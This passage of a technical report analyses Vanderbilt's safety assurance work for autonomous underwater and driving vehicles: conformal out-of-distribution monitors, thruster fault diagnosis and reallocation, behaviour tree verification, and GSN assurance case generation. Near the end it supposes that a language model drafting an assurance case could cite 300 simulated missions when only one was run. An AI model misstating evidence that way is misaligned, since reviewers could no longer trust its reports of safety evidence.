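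The slides by Karsai and colleagues illustrate this step with a monitor's response when the vehicle loses sight of the pipe. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* presents two underwater cases, one in which the vehicle avoids an obstacle and completes its inspection and one in which it loses the pipeline. Neither presentation gives a false-alarm rate, a miss rate or a detection delay for the vehicle, so they show little more than that the monitor ran in the simulation.

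In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy*, a monitor on the simulated BlueROV2 checks whether the side-scan sonar images resemble the training data of the network that finds the pipe. When the monitor's output starts to rise, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed. If the output rises further, the software stops estimating the pipe's position from the images. Once the output returns to normal, the vehicle resumes both the estimates and full speed. The paper's evaluation measures the thruster-fault network's performance, mission time and distance from the planned track, but doesn't measure the sonar monitor separately.

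The staged response is sensible because a false alarm uses only some time and battery charge. However, slowing down may affect the monitor. A side-scan sonar builds its image line by line as the vehicle moves, so the same pipe looks longer at lower speed unless the software corrects for speed. The training data would have to include slow passes, because otherwise slowing down after one alarm could trigger another.

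Where sand covers the pipe, the sonar shows ordinary seafloor, which the monitor may well treat as familiar. Under a separate rule, if the vehicle has not detected the pipe for 120 seconds, a delay chosen to allow for buried sections, it circles until it finds the pipe again.

### Detection rates in driving tests

The group measured its detectors far more thoroughly on cars. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test the braking system, in which one network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images and a second applied the brakes. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images used only values up to 20. Rain affected the camera images but not the car's grip on the road. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

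They then simulated 200 runs, and in 92 of them the rain level passed 20. Across several settings, the detectors caught all 92 and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. Part of this delay comes from the test itself, because the rain level rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame and was still below 30 18 frames after it passed 20.

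These are good results for short runs. But zero false alarms in 108 runs is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of nearly 3 percent per run. A run lasts about seven seconds, so that rate would mean about 14 false alarms an hour, and an underwater inspection can take much longer than a braking manoeuvre. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay under 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 runs they reported. Their low false-alarm count therefore comes from tuning and does not follow from the conformal guarantee. In the 2022 paper, the VAE's values of *M* for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32 percent, and only the running total nearly eliminated the false alarms.

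The 2022 paper adds a test on real camera images from Ford. The networks trained on images from a cloudy drive on freeways and bridges, and the unfamiliar images came from a sunny residential area. Across all settings, the detectors raised no false alarms in 50 normal episodes and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones. This is an easier test than gradually thickening rain because both the weather and the scenery changed.

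A test on single images had a weaker result. Koutsoukos reports an experiment with airport photographs from Boeing. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the detector had to treat people as unknown. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning that a random image of a person scored as stranger than a random image of a known object about 85 percent of the time. The detector could not combine scores over a sequence of frames, so this result better indicates how well the score itself works.

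### Consecutive frames and the conformal guarantee

Developers often assume that training, test and run-time data are all independent draws from the same distribution, which *OOD Detection for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls the closed-world assumption. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change how likely the sequence is. Frames from a moving vehicle don't meet even this weaker condition, because each one resembles the frame before.

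Suppose the vehicle passes an odd but harmless rock, and ten nearly identical frames each get a p-value of 0.05. With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the evidence by 2.24, and the ten together multiply it by 3,125. If the frames were independent, the chance of a value that high in normal conditions would be at most 1 in 3,125. But they are not independent, because they all show the same rock, of a kind that turns up in one normal image out of 20.

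The VAE has a similar problem, since its p-values all come from the same frame. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos treated them as independent and uniformly distributed. In their 2022 paper they state that this is not so and present combining the p-values as a heuristic. For SVDD they chose a window long enough for the average correlation between scores to fall below 0.1, which was about ten frames in the braking test. Scores from neighbouring frames can still be strongly correlated when the average is that low.

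They also recommend shuffling the data before splitting it into training and calibration sets. Shuffling makes the calibration examples look exchangeable, but it has the same weakness as the steering network's random 80/20 split. In the Ford test, almost every calibration frame had a neighbour in the training set. The VAE would reconstruct such frames unusually well, so the calibration scores would be too low, and a new drive in the same weather would look more unusual than it is.

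An engineer could restore the guarantee by counting missions instead of frames. Each calibration mission would contribute only its highest score, and the monitor would raise an alarm if any score in the current mission exceeded a threshold set from those maximums. Missions generated independently in a simulator are exchangeable, so the guarantee would cap the probability of a false alarm per mission. With 24 calibration missions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/25, or 4 percent. A 1 percent cap needs at least 99 missions, a modest number to simulate in Gazebo. The guarantee would cover only missions like the simulated ones.

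### Strange inputs with right answers, and familiar ones with wrong answers

A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still predict errors poorly. In another 2020 test, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network in CARLA. The detectors raised alarms in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Cai and Koutsoukos note that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily cause a large error.

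Changing a sonar setting such as frequency could make every image look unfamiliar while the pipe remained easy to find. According to *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), lower frequencies travel further but show less detail, and frequency also affects how deeply the sound penetrates mud.

One remedy is to weight each pixel's reconstruction error by its influence on the network's output. In the braking test, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which raised its score even though the sign had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead. Weighting reduced this effect but lengthened the average delay, for example from 18.7 to 23.4 frames. However, the weights come from the same network that the monitor is meant to check. If that network's output barely responds to an unfamiliar kind of rock, the rock's pixels get little weight, and the monitor may miss the rock.

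Familiar inputs can also lead to wrong answers. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of change. The table applies them to the pipeline vehicle.

| Kind of change | What differs from training | Pipeline example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | Silt in the water |
| Label shift | How often each answer is right | Many more left bends than right |
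| Concept shift | The right answer to a familiar input | A side current, so the same view calls for a different heading |
| Label concept shift | How the input looks for a given answer | A wider pipe |

Their detector uses a VAE whose code depends on the predicted answer as well as the image, so it could react to a heading that does not suit the image. Concept shift is harder to detect. If the images are the same as in training, a fixed network returns the same headings, and a monitor that receives only images and headings has no unusual input. It could react only after the current had carried the vehicle far enough sideways to change the view. A sensor that measures the current or the vehicle's sideways drift would reveal the problem sooner.

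Later in the project, the team used monitor outputs as one input to a running estimate of risk. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) goes further and predicts whether the vehicle will break a safety rule, even when its inputs are familiar. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its error margin during operation. For example, software can predict how far the vehicle will be from a rock in two seconds, check the prediction when that time comes, and widen the margin after each miss. The long-run share of misses then settles near a chosen target without any assumption that the data are exchangeable. However, the target applies only to the long-run average, so misses could still cluster in the few seconds when the vehicle passes the rock.

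## Thruster faults: detection, confidence and reconfiguration

When a thruster weakens, the vehicle pushes harder on one side than the other and veers off course. Slowing down, which helps when the sonar images look doubtful, does not help here. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Daniel Stojcsics and four colleagues at Vanderbilt gave the simulated BlueROV2 a network that diagnoses the weak thruster, a check on whether to trust the diagnosis, and a controller that rebalances the remaining thrust.

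### Why the vehicle can lose a thruster

Because of its 45-degree angle, each of the four horizontal thrusters pushes the vehicle forward, sideways and round at the same time. In a simplified layout where all four have equal leverage, the front left, front right, rear left and rear right thrusts combine as follows:

forward push = FL + FR + RL + RR

push to the right = FL − FR − RL + RR

turn to the right = FL − FR + RL − RR

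Four thrusts control three motions, so one is spare. The controller uses a larger version of these sums, the thruster allocation matrix, which relates all six thrusters to the vehicle's six possible motions (three directions of travel and three of rotation).

If every horizontal thruster pushes with 10 newtons and the rear right one drops to 6.5, the sums give a rightward turn of 3.5 and a leftward push of 3.5. Cutting the rear left thruster to 6.5 as well brings both back to zero. The vehicle is then slower, because the forward push has fallen from 40 newtons to 33.

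The horizontal thrusters can't compensate if one of the two vertical thrusters is weak, and reducing the other's thrust to match might leave the vehicle without enough to surface. The software therefore only raises a warning for a weak vertical thruster, and the vehicle surfaces if the warning persists.

### Naming the thruster and the loss

The network receives 13 numbers once a second: the six thruster commands, the six propeller speeds and the commanded change of heading. It has three hidden layers of 256, 32 and 16 neurons, with about 12,700 weights, and assigns each input to one of 22 classes. Efficiency here means the share of its normal thrust that a thruster still delivers.

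| Efficiency | Classes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more on all thrusters | 1 | None |
| 50–90% on a horizontal thruster | 16, in bands of ten points for each thruster | Reduce its left or right partner to the middle of the band |
| Below 50% on a horizontal thruster | 4, one for each thruster | Switch off the thruster and its partner |
| Below 90% on a vertical thruster | 1, shared by both | Warn |

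The team treats a loss above 50 percent as a sign of serious damage, such as a fishing net in the propeller or a broken blade, and considers it unsafe to keep the thruster running. A thruster with a smaller loss, for example from seaweed, is still usable. Because the software assumes the loss is in the middle of the diagnosed band, a correct diagnosis leaves the two paired thrusters within five percentage points of each other.

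The data came from 349 simulated missions of 300 seconds each. The team dropped the first 20 seconds of each mission, while the software was starting up, which left almost 98,000 samples. They shuffled these and used 80 percent for training and 20 percent for calibration and validation. The network's accuracy was 92.5 percent on the training samples and 92.6 percent on the validation samples, but only 84.05 percent on new missions. Stojcsics and colleagues attribute the drop to sharper turns in the new missions. The shuffled split may also have made the earlier score too high, because it has the same weakness as the steering network's random split of video frames.

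### Accepting or rejecting the diagnosis

The monitor scores each diagnosis with a second network, which maps the 13 inputs to 16 numbers so that examples of the same class land close together. For every class the software stores one point, the average position of its training examples. The nonconformity score of a class is

distance to that class's point / distance to the nearest other class's point.

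An input that lies 1 unit from the point for "rear right, 60–70 percent" and 4 units from the nearest other point scores 0.25 for that class. Comparing each class's score with the calibration scores gives a p-value for that class, and the p-values determine the credibility and confidence of the diagnosis. The vehicle needs to store only 22 points and the calibration scores.

A further step, the assurance evaluator, turns the two measures into a decision:

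score = *a* × credibility + *b* × confidence, and accept if score > θ.

The threshold θ sets a trade-off between two quantities:

coverage = accepted diagnoses / all diagnoses

risk = wrong accepted diagnoses / accepted diagnoses

Raising θ rejects more diagnoses, which should lower the risk but leaves the vehicle without a diagnosis more often. To choose *a* and *b*, the team tried a grid of values between −1 and 1 on eight test sequences and kept the pair with the lowest average risk across all thresholds, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.3. They ran the vehicle with θ = −0.1.

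The negative weight is surprising, because it means that confidence counts against a diagnosis. Confidence is 1 minus the largest p-value among the other classes, so the rule simplifies to

0.9 *p*₁ + 0.3 *p*₂ > 0.2,

where *p*₁ is the p-value of the network's class and *p*₂ is the largest among the others. A few invented cases illustrate the effect.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | 0.9 *p*₁ + 0.3 *p*₂ | Decision |
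|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.546 | Accept |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.141 | Reject |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 | Accept |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.219 | Accept |

In the last row, the monitor gives almost no support to the network's class and strong support to a different one, yet the evaluator accepts the diagnosis. The rule partly measures whether the input resembles any class. That may work on average, since an input near the edge of a band resembles two neighbouring classes, but the weights may also reflect quirks of only eight sequences. Requiring the network's class to have the largest p-value would remove the worst case.

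The team compared four ways of handling the network's output on the new missions. Recall is the share of real faults detected, and accuracy is the share of all results that are correct.

| Method | Threshold | Recall | Accuracy | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | None | 84.05% | 84.05% | 0% |
| Network's own probability | 0.99 | 21.45% | 33.24% | 81.24% |
| Credibility | 0.6 | 91.64% | 92.37% | 29.50% |
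| Credibility and confidence | −0.1 | 98.37% | 93.85% | 12.54% |

The evaluator beats credibility alone on all three measures. The comparison with the network's own probability is less fair, because a threshold of 0.99 rejects four fifths of the outputs. A lower threshold that rejected 12.54 percent would have made a fairer comparison.

It is also unclear how rejected outputs enter the recall and accuracy figures. If the team had excluded them, keeping only the network's highest-confidence outputs should not have cut accuracy to 33 percent. The figures make more sense if a rejection counts as a diagnosis of "no fault", which is how the vehicle's software treats it. In that case, at least 78 percent of the evaluator's rejections must have occurred while the thrusters were healthy, because only those rejections can correct a wrong answer. The evaluator would then mainly filter out false alarms.

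### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree connects the diagnosis to the rest of the mission. Such trees began as a way to control characters in computer games, according to Serbinowska and Johnson (2022), in *BehaVerify*. A signal, the tick, starts at the root at regular intervals and travels down the branches. The leaves check conditions or perform actions, and each one returns success, failure or "running". Three kinds of node direct the tick:

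- A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running.
- A selector tries its children in order and stops at the first that succeeds or is still running.
- A parallel node runs all its children.

The leaves exchange information through a shared memory, the blackboard.

The BlueROV2's behavior tree has a parallel root with three branches. The first copies sensor readings and monitor outputs to the blackboard and sets a warning when a value crosses its threshold. The second runs the thruster diagnosis, the obstacle avoidance and the program that loads missions. The third is a selector that puts emergency responses ahead of the mission, in this order: low battery, sensor failure, an obstacle too close, the last chance to return home, too great a distance from home, and a lost pipe. If the battery runs low while the vehicle is circling to find the pipe,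 it surfaces. Thruster diagnosis continues throughout because it is on a parallel branch.

A tree is easier to check exhaustively than a neural network. Serbinowska and Johnson translated the BlueROV2's tree into a model for nuXmv, a program that searches every possible sequence of states, and tested two properties for each of five warnings. The stricter property, that a warning always triggers its own surfacing task, held only for low battery. The other four warnings probably fail it by design, since a higher-priority emergency can take over. The looser property, that a warning triggers some surfacing task within the same tick, held for every warning except "home reached". With the fastest encoding, each pair of checks on the full tree took less than four seconds.

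None of these properties concerned thrust reallocation, and the model covers the tree's logic but not the network behind it. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same tool, describes how to include a network by running it on every possible input. The paper's example network, for a drone on a grid, has 10,000 input combinations. The thruster network has 13 inputs, so even ten values for each would make ten trillion combinations. The tool also offers symbolic modes for such cases, but the paper's experiments did not use them.

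In the newer paper, Serbinowska and colleagues also examined a drone tree from another research group, in which some nodes remember which child was running and resume there on the next tick. They found that this memory could cause the drone to skip the check for a critical battery level, and fail to land, if the battery became critical while the drone was still responding to a low battery.

### From onset to continued mission

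One of the published runs follows a mild fault through the whole chain:

1. At 50 seconds, the simulator cuts the rear right thruster to 66.5 percent. The vehicle begins to swing to the right.
2. At the next update, the network receives the commands and propeller speeds and should choose the class "rear right, 60–70 percent".
3. The monitor computes the p-values, and the evaluator accepts or rejects the class.
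4. After an accepted diagnosis, a leaf of the behaviour tree sets the rear left thruster to 65 percent through the allocation matrix.
5. The two rear thrusters now differ by 1.5 points, and the vehicle continues to its next waypoint.

The system reached its decision in under three seconds. The vehicle then reached all five waypoints within the 150-second limit, which it could not do without reallocation.

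In a more severe example, the front left thruster fell to 41 percent during a left turn. Without reconfiguration, the vehicle lacked the torque for its last right turn. In the run with reconfiguration, the diagnosis came one second after the fault, and the software switched off both front thrusters so that the vehicle finished on the rear pair. Its final circling pattern looked different, as expected with half the horizontal thrust gone.

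The team also demonstrated the system while the vehicle followed a pipe. In Vanderbilt University's *CP2 Thruster Degradations* (2021), thruster 1 drops to 79 percent at 50 seconds, and the software detects this within one to five seconds. The toolchain's public release includes this scenario, as ablecps' *Challenge Problem 2*. The test is easy, because in the waypoint missions thruster 1 at 76.5 percent did no measurable harm even when the software did not respond.

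### Results on 60 missions

The paper reports more than 400 simulated runs, but 349 of them supplied the training data. The team tested reallocation by running 60 five-waypoint missions, apparently three for each of the 20 horizontal fault classes, with and without the system. The table gives the average cross-track error (the vehicle's distance from its planned path), calculated from the paper's results for individual thrusters.

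| Efficiency | Front fault, no reallocation | Front fault, reallocation | Rear fault, no reallocation | Rear fault, reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 5.5 m | 1.4 m | 12.4 m | 5.2 m |
| 56.5% | 2.0 m | 1.6 m | 15.0 m | 1.8 m |
| 66.5% | 1.8 m | 1.6 m | 11.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 76.5% | 1.6 m | 1.7 m | 4.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 86.5% | 1.7 m | 1.7 m | 1.9 m | 1.7 m |

A healthy vehicle averaged 1.69 metres. Reallocation therefore brought the vehicle back to normal after nearly every fault. It helped most with rear thrusters, where losing a third of the thrust sent the vehicle far off course. It made no useful difference for front thrusters above 75 percent.

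The vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions without reallocation and six with it. One sentence in the paper attributes the six failures to the runs without the system, which contradicts the paper's own tables. All six involved a rear thruster at 41 percent, and every run in that condition failed. The vehicle apparently cannot complete the course with both rear thrusters switched off.

The failures at 41 percent cast doubt on the 50 percent cut-off. At 56.5 percent, the software kept the weak rear thruster running and matched its partner to it, and the vehicle completed the missions. Doing the same at 41 percent would leave about 70 percent of the forward push, compared with 50 percent with both rear thrusters off. The team had a reason for switching off a badly damaged thruster, but they did not test whether the vehicle could complete the mission with it still running. These missions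 also did not include a thruster that had stopped completely, although the training data did.

The paper's main comparison, an average error of 5.75 metres without reallocation and 1.63 with it, overstates the improvement because the first average covers all 20 fault classes while the second omits the two that still failed. Over all 20, the average error with reallocation is 1.99 metres, which is still a large improvement. Mission time understates the benefit because the averages exclude unfinished missions, which have no completion time. The average was 90.55 seconds without reallocation and 88.21 with it, and the healthy vehicle took 88.67. The paper's summary table appears to swap the figures for the healthy and the reallocated vehicle, but they are too close for this to matter much.

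Reallocation came an average of 2.42 seconds after the fault. Severe faults took about 1.6 seconds and the mildest, at 86.5 percent, took about 4.6. This pattern is sensible because the faults hardest to tell from normal operation also do the least harm.

### Faults outside the 22 classes

A fishing net could catch both rear thrusters at once, but each of the network's fault classes describes a single fault. The network would have to classify the input as a fault in one thruster or as no fault. If it output a fault and the monitor found the input unlike any training example, the evaluator should reject the classification. The software then returns "nominal state" and takes no action.

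The weakest part of the design is that the vehicle's version of the algorithm assumes the thrusters are healthy when the diagnosis is uncertain. The general version returns "no decision" after a rejection, and the paper describes the evaluator as raising an alarm for further investigation. The same vehicle slows down when its sonar monitor is uncertain, and it could respond similarly when a thruster diagnosis stays uncertain for, say, ten seconds.

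The network's inputs also limit which faults it can detect. Thrust grows roughly with the square of propeller speed, so a propeller at 81 percent of its normal speed delivers about 65 percent of its normal thrust, and the network can learn to recognise that. A propeller with a broken blade may turn at its normal speed but produce less thrust. The network receives no measurement of the vehicle's position, speed or actual heading, and no motor current, although the design lists current sensors. The only sign of such a fault would be that the controller keeps commanding heading corrections.

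### What a false alarm does

Responding to a false alarm can do as much harm as a real fault. If all thrusters are healthy but the software accepts a diagnosis of "rear right, 60–70 percent", it cuts the rear left thruster to 65 percent and creates the imbalance that reallocation is meant to correct. In the tests, all six missions with a rear thruster at 66.5 percent and no reallocation failed. A false report of a severe rear fault would switch off both rear thrusters, and all six missions in that state also failed.

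Other mistakes have little effect. Placing a real fault in the neighbouring band leaves a mismatch of 5 to 15 points, which the vehicle tolerates well according to the table. Accuracy gives this error the same weight as a false severe alarm, so on its own it is a poor guide to safety. A better measure would weight each mistake by the cross-track error it causes.

Stojcsics and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for long missions with healthy thrusters. The software makes 3,600 diagnoses an hour, and in the published algorithm one accepted diagnosis is enough to change the controls. One false alarm per thousand diagnoses would mean three or four an hour. The algorithm includes no rule for when to undo a reallocation, so it is unclear how long a mistaken one would last.

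Waiting for several diagnoses to agree would help. Boursinos and Koutsoukos, in *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, tested a version of the evaluator on videos of German traffic signs. Judging one image at a time made the classifier overconfident. Combining the p-values of nine consecutive images cut the average risk from 0.011 to 0.003. However, a sign stays the same throughout a video, while a thruster's condition changes when it fails. At one diagnosis a second, a nine-second window would still contain mostly healthy readings four seconds after a fault. A three-second window might be a better compromise, with a delay of perhaps two seconds.

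### Detection without learning

Engineers have diagnosed thruster faults without neural networks for decades. The usual approach predicts the vehicle's motion from its commands, subtracts the prediction from the measured motion, and examines the difference, called the residual. In the earlier example, the rear right thruster lost 3.5 newtons, so the residual is −3.5 forward, −3.5 to the right and +3.5 in the turn. Each horizontal thruster has its own pattern of signs, and this pattern identifies the rear right one. The size of the residual gives the loss directly, without bands.

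This method would detect a broken blade even when the propeller turns at normal speed, because it measures the thrusters' effect on the vehicle's motion. It can also represent two faults at once, although three measured motions are not always enough to identify which of the four thrusters are faulty. However, it needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves in water. A current or a tangled tether also produces a residual, so an engineer has to set thresholds that ignore such disturbances.

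The learned network doesn't need that model written out, but it still depends on how commands, propeller speeds and faults relate in the simulator. A real thruster with a worn bearing or a different battery voltage may respond differently. The vehicle's sensitivity to rear faults and its recovery after reallocation also come from the simulator's equations of motion. The published examples cover less than a minute of operation on rebalanced thrusters, since the fault came at 50 seconds and a healthy vehicle finished at about 89.

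The team compared the network only with filtered versions of itself. They could also have run a residual detector, or a simple rule that checks each propeller's speed against its command, on the same 60 missions. Without that comparison, the results are much stronger evidence for reallocating thrust than for using a learned fault detector. Matching a weak thruster's partner to it clearly works in the simulator, whichever method finds the fault.

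## Building the assurance case

The project produced many kinds of evidence about its underwater vehicles, including heading errors on a simulated pipe, a proof about steering around a box, and mission results with a weak thruster. None of these alone establishes that a vehicle is safe. The team built assurance cases to connect such results to a safety claim, and drew them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly introduced at the University of York.

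### The notation and the toolchain's additions

A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. The table gives invented examples of its main elements.

| Element | Content | Example for the pipeline vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The vehicle never hits the pipe |
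| Strategy | The reasoning that splits a goal into subgoals | Argue separately about each software component |
| Solution | Evidence for a lowest-level goal | Results of 300 simulated missions |
| Context | The setting in which the claim applies | Inspection of a pipe on the seafloor |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | The water is clear |

A diagram like this makes an argument easier to follow, but it doesn't make the argument good. *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles*, Alif's account of a student project on the Vanderbilt vehicle, gives the example of a system with three independent sensors and a circuit that always picks the middle reading. The argument is that the output stays correct if one sensor fails, and that two sensors are very unlikely to fail in the same way. If all three are sonars and one cloud of silt blinds them together, the second claim no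 longer holds. If an engineer states the sensors' independence in an assumption block, a reviewer can at least challenge it.

In ordinary GSN, a solution can be no more than a label such as "simulation results", and the reader has to find those results and check that they belong to the right version of the vehicle. The toolchain replaces the label with a link. It took this idea from SEAM (Systems Engineering and Assurance Modeling), a tool that the researchers had used to argue that small satellites with off-the-shelf parts would withstand radiation. In their April 2019 paper, Hartsell and colleagues describe two kinds of link:

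- A model reference block connects a claim to a block in the system diagram. The path planner in that paper could be a conventional algorithm or a neural network, so a claim about "the planner" is ambiguous until a link identifies which one it means.
- An evidence source block connects a solution to the data behind it, such as a set of simulated runs or a verification result.

The toolchain also lets engineers break a claim into a logical combination of subclaims. AND requires every subclaim to be true, while OR requires at least one. For example, if either of a car's two independent brakes can stop it, the claim that the car can stop should use OR. Using OR where AND is needed can make a weak argument look strong.

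### The claim that the vehicle never hits the pipe

The team's full safety case for the finned pipeline vehicle had about 100 blocks in several layers. Hartsell and colleagues published a simplified, single-level version that covers only the software controller:

- **Top claim:** the vehicle does not collide with the pipeline.
  - **Subclaim 1:** the neural network path planner outputs a safe heading.
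  - **Subclaim 2:** the engineers have identified the possible dangerous behaviours and mitigated them.

The top claim has an assumption block, and solution blocks support the subclaims. One solution, a statistical analysis of system tests, links to both the simulated test data and the neural network in the system diagram.

This statistical analysis is the natural evidence for subclaim 1. The October 2019 comparison gives only a heading error from one run per network, while the April evaluations also measured the distance from the pipe. Hartsell and colleagues suggested reachable sets as additional evidence but considered them typically insufficient for a whole system. The later obstacle-avoidance proof cannot support subclaim 1 because it concerns a different network.

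"Safe heading" also needs a definition before any test can support it. A testable definition might be that the vehicle stays at least two metres from the pipe in 99 percent of missions on flat seabeds in clear water, with one or two bends of up to 60°. About 300 independent simulated missions without a violation would support that claim at 95 percent confidence. These missions could be run in Gazebo, but an engineer would have to choose the two-metre limit and the conditions.

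Subclaim 2 is harder to support because it claims both that known hazards are under control and that engineers have found every hazard. Engineers can test the response to a known hazard, but finding every hazard takes a systematic search, because a test can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to include. The separate safety controller that Hartsell and colleagues proposed could deal with some of the known hazards. Their model car had one, but they don't mention one in their description of the 2019 underwater vehicle. The team later used bow-tie models to list hazards and the barriers against them more systematically.

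Even if both subclaims are true, the top claim follows only if the second one's list of dangerous behaviours includes failures of the depth control, the steering controller and the fins. The 100-block case may well address these failures in separate branches.

The requirements to keep the pipe in view and maintain a minimum speed prevent the vehicle from satisfying the top claim simply by staying on the surface.

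### Generating the argument from system models

Writing 100 blocks by hand is slow, and large systems need many more. Some safety cases are more than 500 pages long, according to *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023). The Vanderbilt group tried to automate part of the work, starting with the method in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020). The paper's example is automatic emergency braking on a small remote-controlled car that follows another car around an indoor track.

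The method needs a set of system models, an evidence store and a top claim written by a person. The models record which function depends on which component. The evidence store is a table in which each row gives a claim about one component, the type of test behind it and the assumptions under which it holds. The car's table had 14 rows.

The software then repeats three operations:

1. **Seal** searches the evidence store for direct support for a claim. If it finds enough, that branch is finished.
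2. **Expand** handles a claim without direct support. It looks up which components the claim depends on and creates a subclaim for each.
3. **Link** saves finished branches so that the software can reuse them when the same claim appears elsewhere.

In the braking example, the store has no direct evidence that the whole system works, so the software splits the claim into three that must all be true: the car detects the obstacle, measures the distance to it and brakes. Detection depends on the camera, and distance depends on the lidar, a laser range sensor. Braking depends on wheel slip, speed and, when both cars are moving, position. After six rounds, every branch ends at a tested sensor. If a claim lacks sufficient evidence, the software marks it as orphaned, and the argument cannot be completed until someone supplies more.

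| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Collecting models and test results from the toolchain's records | Software |
| Linking each result to a component | Engineer |
| Stating the assumptions behind each result | Engineer |
| Judging whether the evidence is sufficient | Engineer |
| Turning the requirement into a precise top claim | Engineer |
| Searching for evidence and splitting claims | Software |
| Scoring the evidence | Engineer |

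The table describes the tool's design. In 2020 the tool was not yet fully functional, and the group had not yet built it into the toolchain.

The division of work is reasonable, but the example shows how much depends on the manual steps. The top claim should require the distance to the car in front to be at least the safe minimum. The printed formula has the inequality reversed, so it describes a car that is too close. Software that expands the claim by following component links would not detect the error, because the links are the same either way.

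The bigger problem for learned components is that the method can close a branch without evidence about the component itself. The obstacle detector is a neural network, but the software closes its branch when it finds evidence that the camera works. The worked example assumes that the network's weights are correct and does not use the software tests of the detector that are also listed in the store. Applied in the same way to the pipeline vehicle, the method could support "the network returns a safe heading" with a test of the camera, leaving the hardest claim in the case unproved. A better rule would require evidence for the component itself as well as for everything it depends on.

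The search also looks only for support, and where several results could support a claim, it picks the one with the highest confidence. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that safety cases invite confirmation bias, and her advice that developers should try to show when a system becomes unsafe. They also cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which criticised a safety case whose writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Yet if three analyses of an underwater controller proved it safe and a fourth was inconclusive, the search would return one of the three. A simple remedy would be to list the unfavourable results beside each claim.

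### Patterns and language models

*Automated Method for Assurance Case Construction from System Design Models* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem. Hartsell's dissertation, *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* (2021), describes the technique as filling in argument patterns with information from design models and then joining the patterns together.

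A pattern is an argument with blanks. For example, the argument might be that a system is acceptably safe because its engineers have mitigated each hazard in a list, with blanks for the system and the hazards. If the vehicle's hazard model lists a rock, a lost pipe and a low battery, the software creates one subclaim for each. A second pattern could then supply the argument that one hazard is under control because a detector picks it up and a response follows, taking both names from the architecture model. The later toolchain has the models this needs, since Assured Autonomy lists linked models of requirements, functions, hazards and architecture.

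Patterns encourage completeness because a hazard in the model can't be left out of the argument unnoticed, but the argument will still omit any hazard missing from the model. Someone also has to choose suitable patterns. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), an overview of safety assurance, cites later work by Ramakrishna and others on automating that choice.

Pattern-filling software works only on systems already described by a set of models, and many systems are not. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* proposes instead giving the pattern to a language model, which can fill in the blanks from information about the system. A language model could also translate an English requirement into a precise top claim, a step that Ramakrishna and colleagues left to a person but hoped to automate with techniques such as keyword matching.

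The two language-model studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable, so any errors they found are a poor guide to what a model would do now. But a well-written assurance case still needs evidence. A language model could write "300 simulated missions support this claim" when the team had run one. The toolchain's links would help a reviewer catch this, since the reviewer could open the data and count the missions. Someone must still judge whether 300 missions on flat seabeds justify a claim about the North Sea, and a fluent draft may make that step easier to skip.

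### After a new training run

Karsai defines the project's assurance work as building arguments and continuously evaluating them. Suppose the team retrains DAVE-2 on cloudy water. The toolchain stores the new network's test results under a new hash, but the solution in the safety case still points to the old results, which remain intact on the file server. The diagram looks the same, although its evidence now describes a network that is no longer on the vehicle.

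The 2020 workflow language could run the training and evaluation automatically, but the team left updating the safety case to future work. Assured Autonomy describes the later release's links between safety cases, models and evidence as a means of explanation and traceability, not as a way to update the argument. An engineer would therefore have to notice the new result or a failed proof, change the link, and decide whether the claim still holds. Link adds a further risk, because a saved branch could remain after the result that supported it no longer holds. Ramakrishna and colleagues do not describe a rule for discarding such a branch.

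Older tools had already solved part of this. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) generates assurance cases from an architecture model, logical rules and the results of formal analyses. When the model changes, it updates the case to keep the argument consistent with the design and checks for broken assumptions. Engineers have to write the claims and rules by hand.

The Vanderbilt group returned to the problem under the same DARPA contract. Karsai and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Assurance Provenance*, called it the next challenge in software documentation. The resulting tools, called CAID (Continuous Assurance-Integrated Development), track dependencies among source code, models, test results and assurance cases. In Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues, in *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*, the example is again the BlueROV2, and one requirement is that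 it returns home safely in every scenario. The argument has four parts:

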